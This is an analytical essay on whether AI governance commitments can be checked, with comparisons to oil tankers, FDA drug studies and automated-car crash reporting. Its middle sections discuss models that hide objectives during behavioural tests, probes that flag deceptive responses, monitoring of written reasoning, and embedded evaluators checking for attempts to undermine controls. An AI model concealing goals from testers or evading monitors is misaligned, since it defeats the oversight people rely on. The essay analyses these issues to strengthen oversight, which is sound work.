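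The 5 per cent figure is therefore not a compliance rate. If 20 of the 267 employers used software that the law covers, 14 audits would mean a compliance rate of 70 per cent. If 200 did, the rate would be 7 per cent. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied. Of those, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another had stopped using the software for jobs in New York City.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers also backed away from these tools. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that gave up biased software because of the law from one that ignored the law.

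Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024, which took them hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of the audits. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this comparison has the same problem.

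The published audits also leave out people whose demographic data is missing. In the example with 200 applicants, suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and the software rejected them all. An auditor who leaves them out gets a ratio of 0.8. If all 20 were women, the true ratio would be 0.67. After allowing for missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools that appeared to pass the federal rule of thumb could fail it.

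Employers have a reason to publish only good results, because a bad one could help a rejected candidate sue. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The fine for a single violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer might well advise a client to risk the fine. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how candid to be in an incident report.

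### Two reviews of the same companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. The city department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had a workbook for these reviews but didn't use it, and didn't ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have.

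The 17 are potential violations that no court has ruled on, and one company may account for several of them. But the way the companies were selected makes the result more worrying. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had already published audits and appeared on researchers' lists, so the department's review couldn't reveal anything about employers that hadn't published one. Timko and Schmidt's firm advises on these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but how the companies were selected doesn't depend on their opinion.

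The department otherwise relied mainly on complaints, an approach that McCubbins and Schwartz called a "fire alarm" and thought sensible for watching government agencies. It worked badly here, since rejected candidates usually can't tell that a tool was used. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report an employer that used one without the required audit. Anyone who did complain also might not get through. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department, and the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

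The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, look for unreported violations, or fully investigate the comptroller's findings. Without these steps, the department is unlikely to detect widespread non-compliance even if it exists. Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller believes the law lets the department act without a complaint, though Wright and colleagues had read it as giving the department no power to investigate without one.

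Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new mayor has given the department more money, staff and technical expertise, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. It advises companies to list their hiring tools. If many more audits appear in 2027 with the law unchanged, that would be good evidence that the agency's limited resources were the obstacle.

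### Requirements that governments set for themselves

Government agencies should be easier to audit than private employers, since it is usually clear which agencies a requirement covers. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that used public records to check whether the government had carried out 45 federal AI requirements. The reviewers could confirm this for fewer than 40 per cent, or at most 17.

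The other 28 or more were unverified, though agencies may have carried out some of them. A thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence of failure if the requirement was to publish something, but an agency could have written an internal plan or trained staff without leaving a public record. A single percentage for all 45 requirements combines both kinds of case.

Requirements can also change faster than anyone can audit them. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both duties but kept the requirement, in place since 2020, that agencies inventory their AI systems. An agency that never set up an opt-out could fail an audit under the first memorandum and pass under the second without changing its practices.

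Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish between a duty that an agency owes to its superiors and a right that an affected person can enforce. North Carolina, for instance, directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but specifies that the directive creates no enforceable right. A person who never gets a notice can't make the agency send one, so compliance depends on officials checking each other.

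Those officials may depend on what agencies choose to tell them. City & State New York (2026) describes a state audit that criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its March report listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies have become more candid, or just that they use more AI.

### When silence is evidence of a breach

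All these audits relied mainly on published information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main danger in this, which is that a company could keep a commitment and still score zero on it if it disclosed nothing. This could have happened with seven of the eight White House commitments, since only one was a promise to publish information. A company might even have a good reason to keep its security measures secret, since a detailed account of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

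Suppose a company does 80 per cent of what it promised on public reporting and the same share on security, but researchers can see all of its public reports and only a quarter of its security work. It would score 80 per cent for reporting and 20 per cent for security, and a reader would conclude that it neglects security. The actual scores for model-weight security may be low partly for this reason, though companies may also protect their weights badly. Researchers can't use public documents to separate the two explanations.

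An auditor can learn more from silence when outsiders know that the promise or duty applies and when anyone who complied would have to leave visible evidence.

| Promise or duty | Do outsiders know whom it covers? | Would compliance be visible? | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Mostly | Not necessarily | Little |
| Reward outsiders who find faults | Yes | Yes, since outsiders have to know about the reward | Probably a broken promise |
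| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | Yes | A broken promise |
| Publish a bias audit (New York City) | No | Yes, after a careful search | Little |
| Federal AI requirements | Usually | For some of them | It depends on the requirement |

By this standard, the 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report faults reflects worse on the companies than the 17 per cent for protecting model weights. Eight of the sixteen companies showed no evidence of offering such rewards for their AI systems, and a reward is of little use if outsiders don't know about it.

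To make compliance easier to check, New York City could require every employer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with a penalty for false statements. An employer that published neither would then be breaking the law, whether or not it used such a tool. A company could let an auditor privately inspect the security of its model weights and publish only the conclusion. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies regularly explain how they have met each promise, and they praise a page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about them. These explanations would make omissions easier to find, but they would still be the company's own account.

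### Legal force or checkability

The figures don't show that making a promise binding makes people less likely to keep it, even though the voluntary promises scored highest. Companies scored about 53 per cent on the White House commitments, while reviewers could verify less than 40 per cent of the federal requirements and found audits from 5 per cent of employers in New York City. The 5 per cent is a share of all the employers in the sample, many of which may have had no duty. The White House score includes some very easy points, such as one that all sixteen companies got for belonging to a government-run consortium. A large AI company also has more to gain from publicising its good behaviour than a federal agency does.

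Comparing promises within the White House study avoids some of these problems. The same sixteen companies made all the promises, yet scores ranged from zero to 100 per cent. Legal force can't explain that range, since none of the promises was legally binding. Promises that are easier to check may score higher because companies work harder where outsiders can see the result, or because researchers can give credit only for what they see. Visibility clearly wasn't enough to produce a high score for the promise to reward people who report faults. Cost and self-interest may matter as much, since a report on a model's abilities helps to sell it, while a reward programme costs money and produces bad news.

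In New York City, the law was binding and the 32 companies' audits were public, but the department's review still missed most of what the comptroller's review found. A duty that can be checked is no use if the person responsible for checking it is careless. Comparing the two reviews can't show whether better checks would have made employers comply, because both came after the employers had acted.

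The evidence slightly favours checkability over legal force as a predictor of whether commitments are carried out, but it is weak. The White House study contains 480 judgements, but all of them concern voluntary promises, so they count as one case in a comparison of binding and voluntary texts. The New York City law and the federal requirements add only two more cases, with different parties responsible for different tasks.

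California's law makes a better test possible. Several companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks have been legally required to do so since January 2026. Researchers could compare each company's frameworks from before and after that date, using Seoul signatories that the law doesn't cover as a comparison group. They could measure how specific the frameworks are and how often companies weaken them. They would need evidence from inside the companies to find out whether the companies do the monitoring their frameworks describe.

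## Technical studies of whether compliance can be checked

Calls for monitoring may stay vague simply because nobody yet knows how to measure what is being asked for. If so, a drafter who leaves out the details isn't hiding a disagreement, and the details should follow once researchers find a reliable measurement. If the theories about cost and opposition are right, though, better measurement won't be enough.

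### What tests of behaviour can establish

Seth and Sankarapu's position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) comes closest to making this case. It argues that governments increasingly rely on claims about AI models that nobody can verify by testing how the models behave. Such tests can show that a model has an ability, because one success is enough, but they can't show in the same way that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one.

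Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then behaves well in 1,000 tests. If a model with such an objective would misbehave in one test in a hundred, the clean record cuts the chance to about one in 200,000, but if such a model would behave well in every test, the chance is still 10 per cent. The developer can't tell from the test results which assumption is right.

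Seth and Sankarapu compare the access to a model that 21 laws, guidelines and other texts assume with the access outside evaluators have. They use a scale from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues:

| Level of access | What the evaluator can use |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers, through its normal interface |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as summaries of the training data |
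| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal workings or logs, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| White-box | The full weights, the training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever officials can demand under their legal powers, as in China |

The last level doesn't fit the scale well because it describes who is looking rather than how much they can see. An official with legal powers might still read only documents.

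Each text's rating compares the level of access assumed by the evidence it accepts with the highest level that evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. A text is green if evaluators had at least the assumed level. If they had less, it is amber when a confidential access arrangement could close the gap, and red when evaluators don't yet have the necessary access at scale. Sixteen texts are amber and three are red. Singapore's testing scheme is partly green, and a UN resolution has no rating.

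California's SB 53 is one of three texts that Seth and Sankarapu rate red. The law requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents. Seth and Sankarapu infer that developers must therefore be able to establish, among other things, that a model has no hidden objectives. The law accepts the developer's own reports as evidence, and Seth and Sankarapu code this evidence as behavioural and outside-the-box access. They chose the red rating because that access can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

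Seth and Sankarapu's red rating for SB 53 doesn't follow their own rule, which compares the access that the accepted evidence assumes with the access evaluators have. Evaluators already run behavioural tests and sometimes see documents. The rating is red only because Seth and Sankarapu switch to asking whether outsiders could prove a much stronger claim. SB 53 doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has the same two access codes as SB 53 but is rated amber.

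Seth and Sankarapu also checked only four of the tally's 21 rows against the original legal texts, and they refer to four red rows although their table has three. Their argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the tally, but the tally is poor evidence of how many laws have this problem.

These studies usefully distinguish checking whether a developer complied with a law from verifying that a model is safe. California can check whether a developer published its framework and reported an incident within 15 days, even if nobody can establish what the model would do in every situation. So a legislature can write a complete monitoring duty even if it can't require proof of safety.

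### Looking inside the model

Researchers are trying to verify the stronger claims by examining a model's internal workings. One method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers a model computes. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

A probe with those error rates would still be hard to use as a legal trigger. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Roughly one alert in a hundred would be real, so a duty to report every alert would overwhelm a regulator. A duty to investigate alerts and report confirmed cases would be more practical, but it would require staff.

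Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods aren't ready to be compulsory. They propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier repeats a developer's measurements in a secure computing environment and publishes the outcome, even if the measurements fail. They think simpler versions are feasible now for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

### Rules that software can apply and rules that need judgement

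Many monitoring duties have nothing to do with hidden objectives. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, April 2026) sorts the aims of AI standards by how well they convert into technical controls. Logging, approval steps, limited access rights and data retention limits convert relatively well, while fairness, proportionality and effects on society don't, because judging them requires someone to weigh the circumstances.

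Koch asks whether the software can see the relevant facts before an agent acts, whether the rule is definite, how much judgement applying it takes, and whether the control leaves clear evidence. Koch also asks whether the harm must be prevented in advance and how easily someone could undo a mistake.

Koch's main example is an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. Software can check that a supplier is on an approved list, hold any purchase above €5,000 until a person approves it, and record every action that changes something so that an auditor can replay it later. But it can't determine in advance whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly. Koch leaves that to the system's design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

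By this standard, the AI Act's requirement for "proportionate" monitoring is a rule that needs judgement. Better measurement wouldn't settle how much monitoring is proportionate for a hospital, because that depends on how the hospital weighs cost, privacy and risk. A regulator or court has to decide. Logging and approval steps are already possible. A lack of science therefore isn't the obstacle to most of the aims on Koch's two lists.

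Recognising a dangerous action automatically is harder. Koch cites a study in which advanced models, without special safeguards, recognised fewer than 60 per cent of high-risk actions on the web. A law could therefore more easily require approval for every payment above a fixed sum than for every "dangerous" action.

Under Koch's method, an organisation also names the evidence each control produces and the person responsible for it. It doesn't have to specify who outside the organisation receives that evidence or what happens if nobody produces it, so a perfectly designed log could still fail the last two parts of the five-part test. Koch says the method is a proposal, not an empirical study, and has yet to show that different people would sort the same rules in the same way.

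### The call to preserve models' written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations warned that this opportunity might not last. They asked frontier developers to create standard tests of how well the reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

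The call names who should act and describes the work fairly well, but it sets no deadline, and nobody checks whether the work is done. No law has since filled those gaps. Neither the EU AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a developer to keep a model's reasoning readable. The EU's code of practice, published the same month as the call, mentions transparency into written reasoning only as an example of an emerging safety measure.

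Companies and evaluators have done more voluntarily. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) cites the call alongside METR's early tests, in which one model reviewed another's actions and tried to tell whether it was pursuing a second task. METR also measured how much seeing the other model's reasoning helped the reviewing model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Seth and Sankarapu's table lists less access for METR, so their assessment of what evaluators can see was already somewhat out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that evaluators now find some models harder to monitor.

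The lack of a standard test is a good reason not to set a legal minimum for readability yet, but not a reason to let developers delete the record. If a developer ran 100,000 agents and each wrote a million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, the record would grow by 400 gigabytes a day, at about four bytes per token. A year's record would be 146 terabytes, which would fit on about ten large hard drives. Keeping users' conversations would raise privacy problems, but a law could start with agents in internal tests, where privacy is much less of a concern.

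### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier in development. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had an interest in this argument because it wanted to do embedded evaluations itself, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

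In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this access. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

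OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower arrangement than Anthropic's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to study selected tests for problems such as deception. They can see raw reasoning and use at least one internal-only model, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

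Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal attempts to undermine its controls. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

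| Part of the test | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Anthropic, by its own promise | OpenAI, by agreement |
| On what and when | Models, incidents and safety practices; ongoing | Selected alignment tests; six weeks |
| What they must do | Give access close to that of its own risk staff | Give access to agreed models and records |
| Who receives the result, by when | The public, after redactions; no fixed date | The public, after redactions, and a board committee in full; no fixed date |
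| Who checks, with what consequence | METR can report problems; no legal penalty | Transluce can report refusals; no legal penalty |

These are voluntary commitments, so they don't pass the test. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a pledge doesn't give METR or Transluce a right to stay. California's new framework for independent verification organisations doesn't oblige a developer to admit one either.

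Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges wrote this before the terms came out, but the promise not to block publication doesn't answer the objection, because a company can keep it and still end the access. Transluce's published terms have no clause on early termination. Its pilot ends after six weeks, and a larger assessment planned for early 2027 depends on a further agreement.

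Assessors can still publish unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, a broader right than under the October terms.

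A House of Commons committee has since asked for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the redacted material could help competitors. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. METR has already made the measurements, so the dispute is only about who may see them.

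### How much the missing science explains

| What a duty could require | Is it possible now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report known incidents within a set number of days | Yes | In most jurisdictions, a binding duty with a deadline and a penalty |
| Keep agents' logs for a set period | Yes | A rule on which logs to keep and for how long |
| Test for a dangerous ability | Partly, since a failed test doesn't rule it out | Agreed methods and pass marks |
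| Show that written reasoning can still be monitored | Only with early tests | A standard measure |
| Show that a model has no hidden objective | No | A reliable method |

Incident reporting needed no scientific advance, yet only three of the 27 reporting provisions that Schwab and colleagues found had both a deadline and a consequence. This suggests that technical immaturity isn't the main obstacle, since duties in the first two rows would then be common and complete. Duties on developers to evaluate their models were rarer still. Technical difficulty may be part of the reason, but evaluation also costs companies more, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

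Better monitors would help companies notice incidents, but OpenAI hadn't applied its existing monitors to the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's delayed technical standards are a better example of technical immaturity, though companies and governments also have to agree on standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them, but filling these gaps mostly requires decisions about access and money.

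The techniques are therefore too immature for a law to sensibly demand proof that a model has no hidden objectives, and this probably also partly explains why duties to evaluate models are rare. It does little to explain why deadlines, recipients and penalties are missing. Legislators who want better science also have a reason to require logs first, because researchers need records of real misbehaviour to test whether their monitors would have caught it.

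## Oil tankers, drug studies and automated cars before and after the rule changed

Legislators can keep a goal but change the form of the duty without waiting for better measurements. They can require something inspectors can already see, or make a promise legally binding. Governments did this for oil tankers, American drug studies and automated cars. The goal stayed much the same in each case, so the results give some idea of how much the form of the duty matters.

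### Tankers: limits on oil, then rules about tanks

Before regulation, a tanker that had delivered its cargo filled some of its empty tanks with seawater, as ballast to steady the ship, and washed out others. Oil clinging to the tank walls mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching the next port. Ronald Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the leftover oil at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tonnes on an average voyage. Together, tankers discharged a million tonnes or more of oil a year.

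International rules first limited how much oil a ship could discharge. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, kept such limits but also required equipment that reduced how much oily water ships produced. The two options were separate ballast tanks, which never hold oil, and crude oil washing, in which the crew cleans the tanks with crude from the cargo instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, tankers built from 1980 to 1982 needed separate tanks, and later ones needed both.

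| Rule | How an outsider could notice a violation | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of the coast | An aircraft or naval patrol sees a slick | Courts of the country that saw it |
| At most 60 litres per mile farther out | The same | Courts of the country where the ship is registered |
| At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per voyage | An inspector at the loading port finds suspiciously clean tanks | Courts of either country |
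| Separate ballast tanks or crude oil washing | An inspector looks, in any port or during construction | The inspecting country, which can prosecute or detain the ship |

On each voyage, a tanker that carried 100,000 tonnes of oil could legally discharge less than seven of the 400 tonnes left in its tanks, but violations were hard to prove. Mitchell observes that countries with large shipping industries had little interest in regulating them, and that the countries most concerned about the sea could do little about it.

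Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compared compliance with the discharge limits and the equipment requirements, and found it "dramatically higher" for the equipment requirements. Drawing on Mitchell's figures, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit between 1954 and 1978, and that compliance with the requirement for separate ballast tanks was "almost perfect".

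The first figure measures oil and the second measures ships, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The comparison is still unusually good because MARPOL applied both kinds of rule to the same countries in the same years, so a general change in shipping or public opinion should have affected both.

Cost can't explain the result either, since the equipment cost more than careful handling of the residue. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Careful handling could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil, though much of that probably went to the cargo's owner, who often wasn't the shipowner.

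The main difference was the consequence of a violation an inspector found. Every tanker needed a certificate showing that it had the equipment. Under the treaty text that InforMEA reproduces, a country that found a ship without a valid certificate had to keep it from sailing until it could do so without an unreasonable threat to the sea, though the country could let it go to a repair yard. Downs and colleagues quote Mitchell's estimate that detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day. At that rate, 250 days of detention would have used up the $5 million an owner had saved by leaving out the tanks, and the owner would still have had to deal with the missing tanks.

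Separate tanks also limited the damage when a crew cheated. The National Research Council's *Oil in the Sea III* (2003) estimates that a crude oil tanker with separate tanks whose discharge monitor was broken or bypassed would release 38 tonnes of oil a year. Its figures for similar tankers without separate tanks work out at about 500 tonnes each.

These figures were calculated rather than measured, and the Council's compliance rates were assumed. The Council started with rates from a 1990 study, which had assumed 80 to 99 per cent compliance depending on the size of the tanker, and raised the lowest to 90 per cent because ships had come under closer scrutiny. On those assumptions, tankers released about 36,000 tonnes of oil a year, four-fifths of it from the 8 per cent that broke the rules. That total is far below a million tonnes, but it can't be used to prove that compliance was good,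 because the estimate assumes it was.

### Other explanations for the tanker result

Downs and colleagues accept Mitchell's comparison but dispute other scholars' conclusion from it that countries mostly keep their treaties without punishment, as long as the rules are clear and everyone can see what the others do. They reply that detaining a tanker is a heavy punishment. The tanker case can't show which explanation is right, because the equipment rules made violations easier both to see and to punish.

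They also argue that high compliance often means a treaty required little. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, since most of the emissions cuts came before countries ratified it.

Barker and Allsop's *Crude Oil Washing* describes how BP Shipping adopted the method on its largest tankers because it saved time, before the 1978 conference accepted it as an alternative to separate tanks on existing ships. Owners who installed it may therefore have been following their own interests. Separate tanks on new ships are much better evidence that the rule changed what owners did, because the tanks earned them nothing.

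American law may also deserve some of the credit. The US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) explains how officers should enforce similar equipment requirements under a 1978 US statute. An owner who wanted to deliver oil to the United States would have needed the equipment even without the treaty. This weakens the case for the treaty but not for equipment rules, since the American law also required equipment.

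Pressure from the United States also helps explain the timing. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how the United States replaced Britain as the main country pushing for action. It had more power than Britain, wanted action more strongly, and could learn from more than fifteen years of failed rules. It proposed double hulls, and most shipping countries accepted separate tanks largely to avoid that more expensive requirement. Tanker accidents had added to the pressure, including the wreck of the *Argo Merchant* off Massachusetts in December 1976, though accidental spills are a different problem from captains emptying their tanks on purpose.

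Equipment is less effective when a crew can switch it off. Ships must also carry monitors that measure the oil in the water they discharge and sound an alarm if there is too much. An inspector can see that a monitor is there, but not whether the crew bypassed it earlier. Riviera's *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* describes a similar problem with a later set of rules, under which ships carry approved equipment for treating ballast water but nobody has to check the water they discharge.

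Illegal dumping also continues. Seas At Risk's *The State of Shipping and Oceans* (2023) attributes 90 per cent of the oil that ships discharge to deliberate dumping of waste from routine operations, and calls prosecutions rare. Seas At Risk is a campaign group, and its figure covers all ships and includes engine-room waste, which separate ballast tanks don't reduce. The figure is a share of the oil still discharged, so it could be high even if the total has fallen a great deal.

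A developer's software for monitoring AI agents is more like the oil monitor than the ballast tank. A rule requiring developers to own such software would be easy to check, but it could miss a failure like OpenAI's in July 2026, when the company had monitors and didn't use them.

### Drug studies: the same promise with a penalty

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it often wants further studies, for instance of rare side effects that earlier trials were too small to detect. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes postmarketing requirements, which are studies that a statute or regulation requires, from postmarketing commitments, which the company agrees in writing to conduct but is not legally required to.

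Before 2007, most of these studies were commitments, which companies made to the FDA in writing. The FDA could require a study only in special cases, such as for drugs it had approved early on limited evidence. A law that President Bush signed on 27 September 2007 let it require studies of serious safety risks, set timetables and seek fines. Since companies had already been promising the agency particular studies, this comes close to an experiment that changes only the consequence of failing to do them.

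The law also ordered the FDA to review the whole backlog of open studies every year and "assign start dates and estimated completion dates", according to an FDA report on the backlog. ECA Academy's *Annual Report Forms for Postmarketing Requirements* lists the milestones studies now have: a draft plan, a final plan, the end of the study and the final report. Companies must report their progress every year, within 60 days of the anniversary of the drug's approval, according to the FDA (2025). They must continue until the agency finds that they have completed the study, or that it is no longer feasible or useful.

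The share of drug studies running late appears much higher after the rule changed than before. In September 2006 the FDA counted 1,259 open commitments for drugs other than biological products, and classed 31 of them, about 2 per cent, as delayed. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports that 70 per cent of 1,636 open requirements were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year, and the other 30 per cent had missed a date.

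But companies weren't more punctual in 2006. They hadn't begun 899 of the 1,259 studies, and the agency could class a study with no start date as "pending" for years because it couldn't be late. The 2007 law introduced dates, which made delays visible. Anyone who compared the two percentages without reading the definitions would conclude that the law had made companies slower.

The definitions still cause confusion. Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA provides update on status of postmarketing reports and commitments*, quotes the FDA as saying that few studies were delayed in 2022. That may not conflict with 30 per cent being off schedule two years later, because a study whose final report arrived a year late counts as "submitted", not "delayed", even though it missed its original date.

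Counting only open studies also exaggerates lateness, because late studies stay open longer. Suppose 100 studies start every year. Eighty finish on time after four years, and the other 20 miss their first milestone after one year and take eight years in all. At any moment 480 studies are open and 140 of them, or 29 per cent, are late, although only 20 per cent of studies ever run late. It would be fairer to follow all the studies that started in one year until they finish.

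In 2024, 80 per cent of the 386 open commitments were on schedule, a higher share than for requirements. This doesn't show that legal force is useless, because the FDA doesn't assign studies to the two groups at random. It requires a study when it is worried about a serious risk, or when a law demands one in children, and such studies may be harder to run. The mix of studies has changed more clearly than their punctuality, and about four-fifths of open studies are now requirements. Pink Sheet's *Throwing The Postmarketing Switch* (2011) links to an earlier report that requirements were already growing in number while commitments declined.

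The law allows fines of up to $250,000 for a violation, and up to $10 million in one proceeding if a company continues the violation after a warning. The FDA has seldom if ever fined a company for a late study, so any improvement probably came more from the deadlines and yearly reports than from actual fines. The threat of fines may still have had some effect.

The law also forbids a company to ship a drug while it is in breach of a study requirement. This resembles detaining a tanker, but it is much harder to do. Another tanker can carry the oil, whereas patients may have nothing else to take, as the company knows, if the FDA stops sales of a cancer drug because a study is late.

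Congress acted three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, which had raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes in the millions of people who took it. The scandal put safety studies on the agenda, but the law probably passed that September because it also renewed the fees that drug companies pay towards the FDA's reviews, which were due to lapse at the end of the month. Companies wanted quick reviews, so blocking the law would have hurt them.

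### Automated cars: from safety brochures to crash reports

The third case concerns AI directly. From 2017 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited companies developing automated cars to publish voluntary safety assessments. Most of these read more like brochures than records. Companies chose what to include and didn't have to list crashes.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the invitation with a duty in June 2021. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. It applies to manufacturers and operators "named in and served with" the order (NHTSA, 2021), so each company on the list knows it is included. New York City's employers, by contrast, decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them.

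The rule also specified when a company had to report a crash. A report was required if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and somebody died, went to hospital or was hit while on foot or otherwise unprotected, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. The 30-second window matters because a driver often grabs the wheel just before impact, and a company could otherwise truthfully say that the system was off when the car crashed. The first report was due within a day.

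The order covers all five questions in the test, including the last. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A year later the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

NHTSA published its first results in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems and 130 involving automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. That count made headlines but gave little indication of whether Tesla's cars were more dangerous than others.

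The deadline for reporting a crash runs from when the company receives notice of it, as NHTSA explains in a 2026 filing. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. One, whose cars transmit data automatically, learns of 90, while the other relies on customer complaints and learns of 15. The first will look six times as dangerous, though both have obeyed the reporting order. California's incident reports from AI developers have the same problem.

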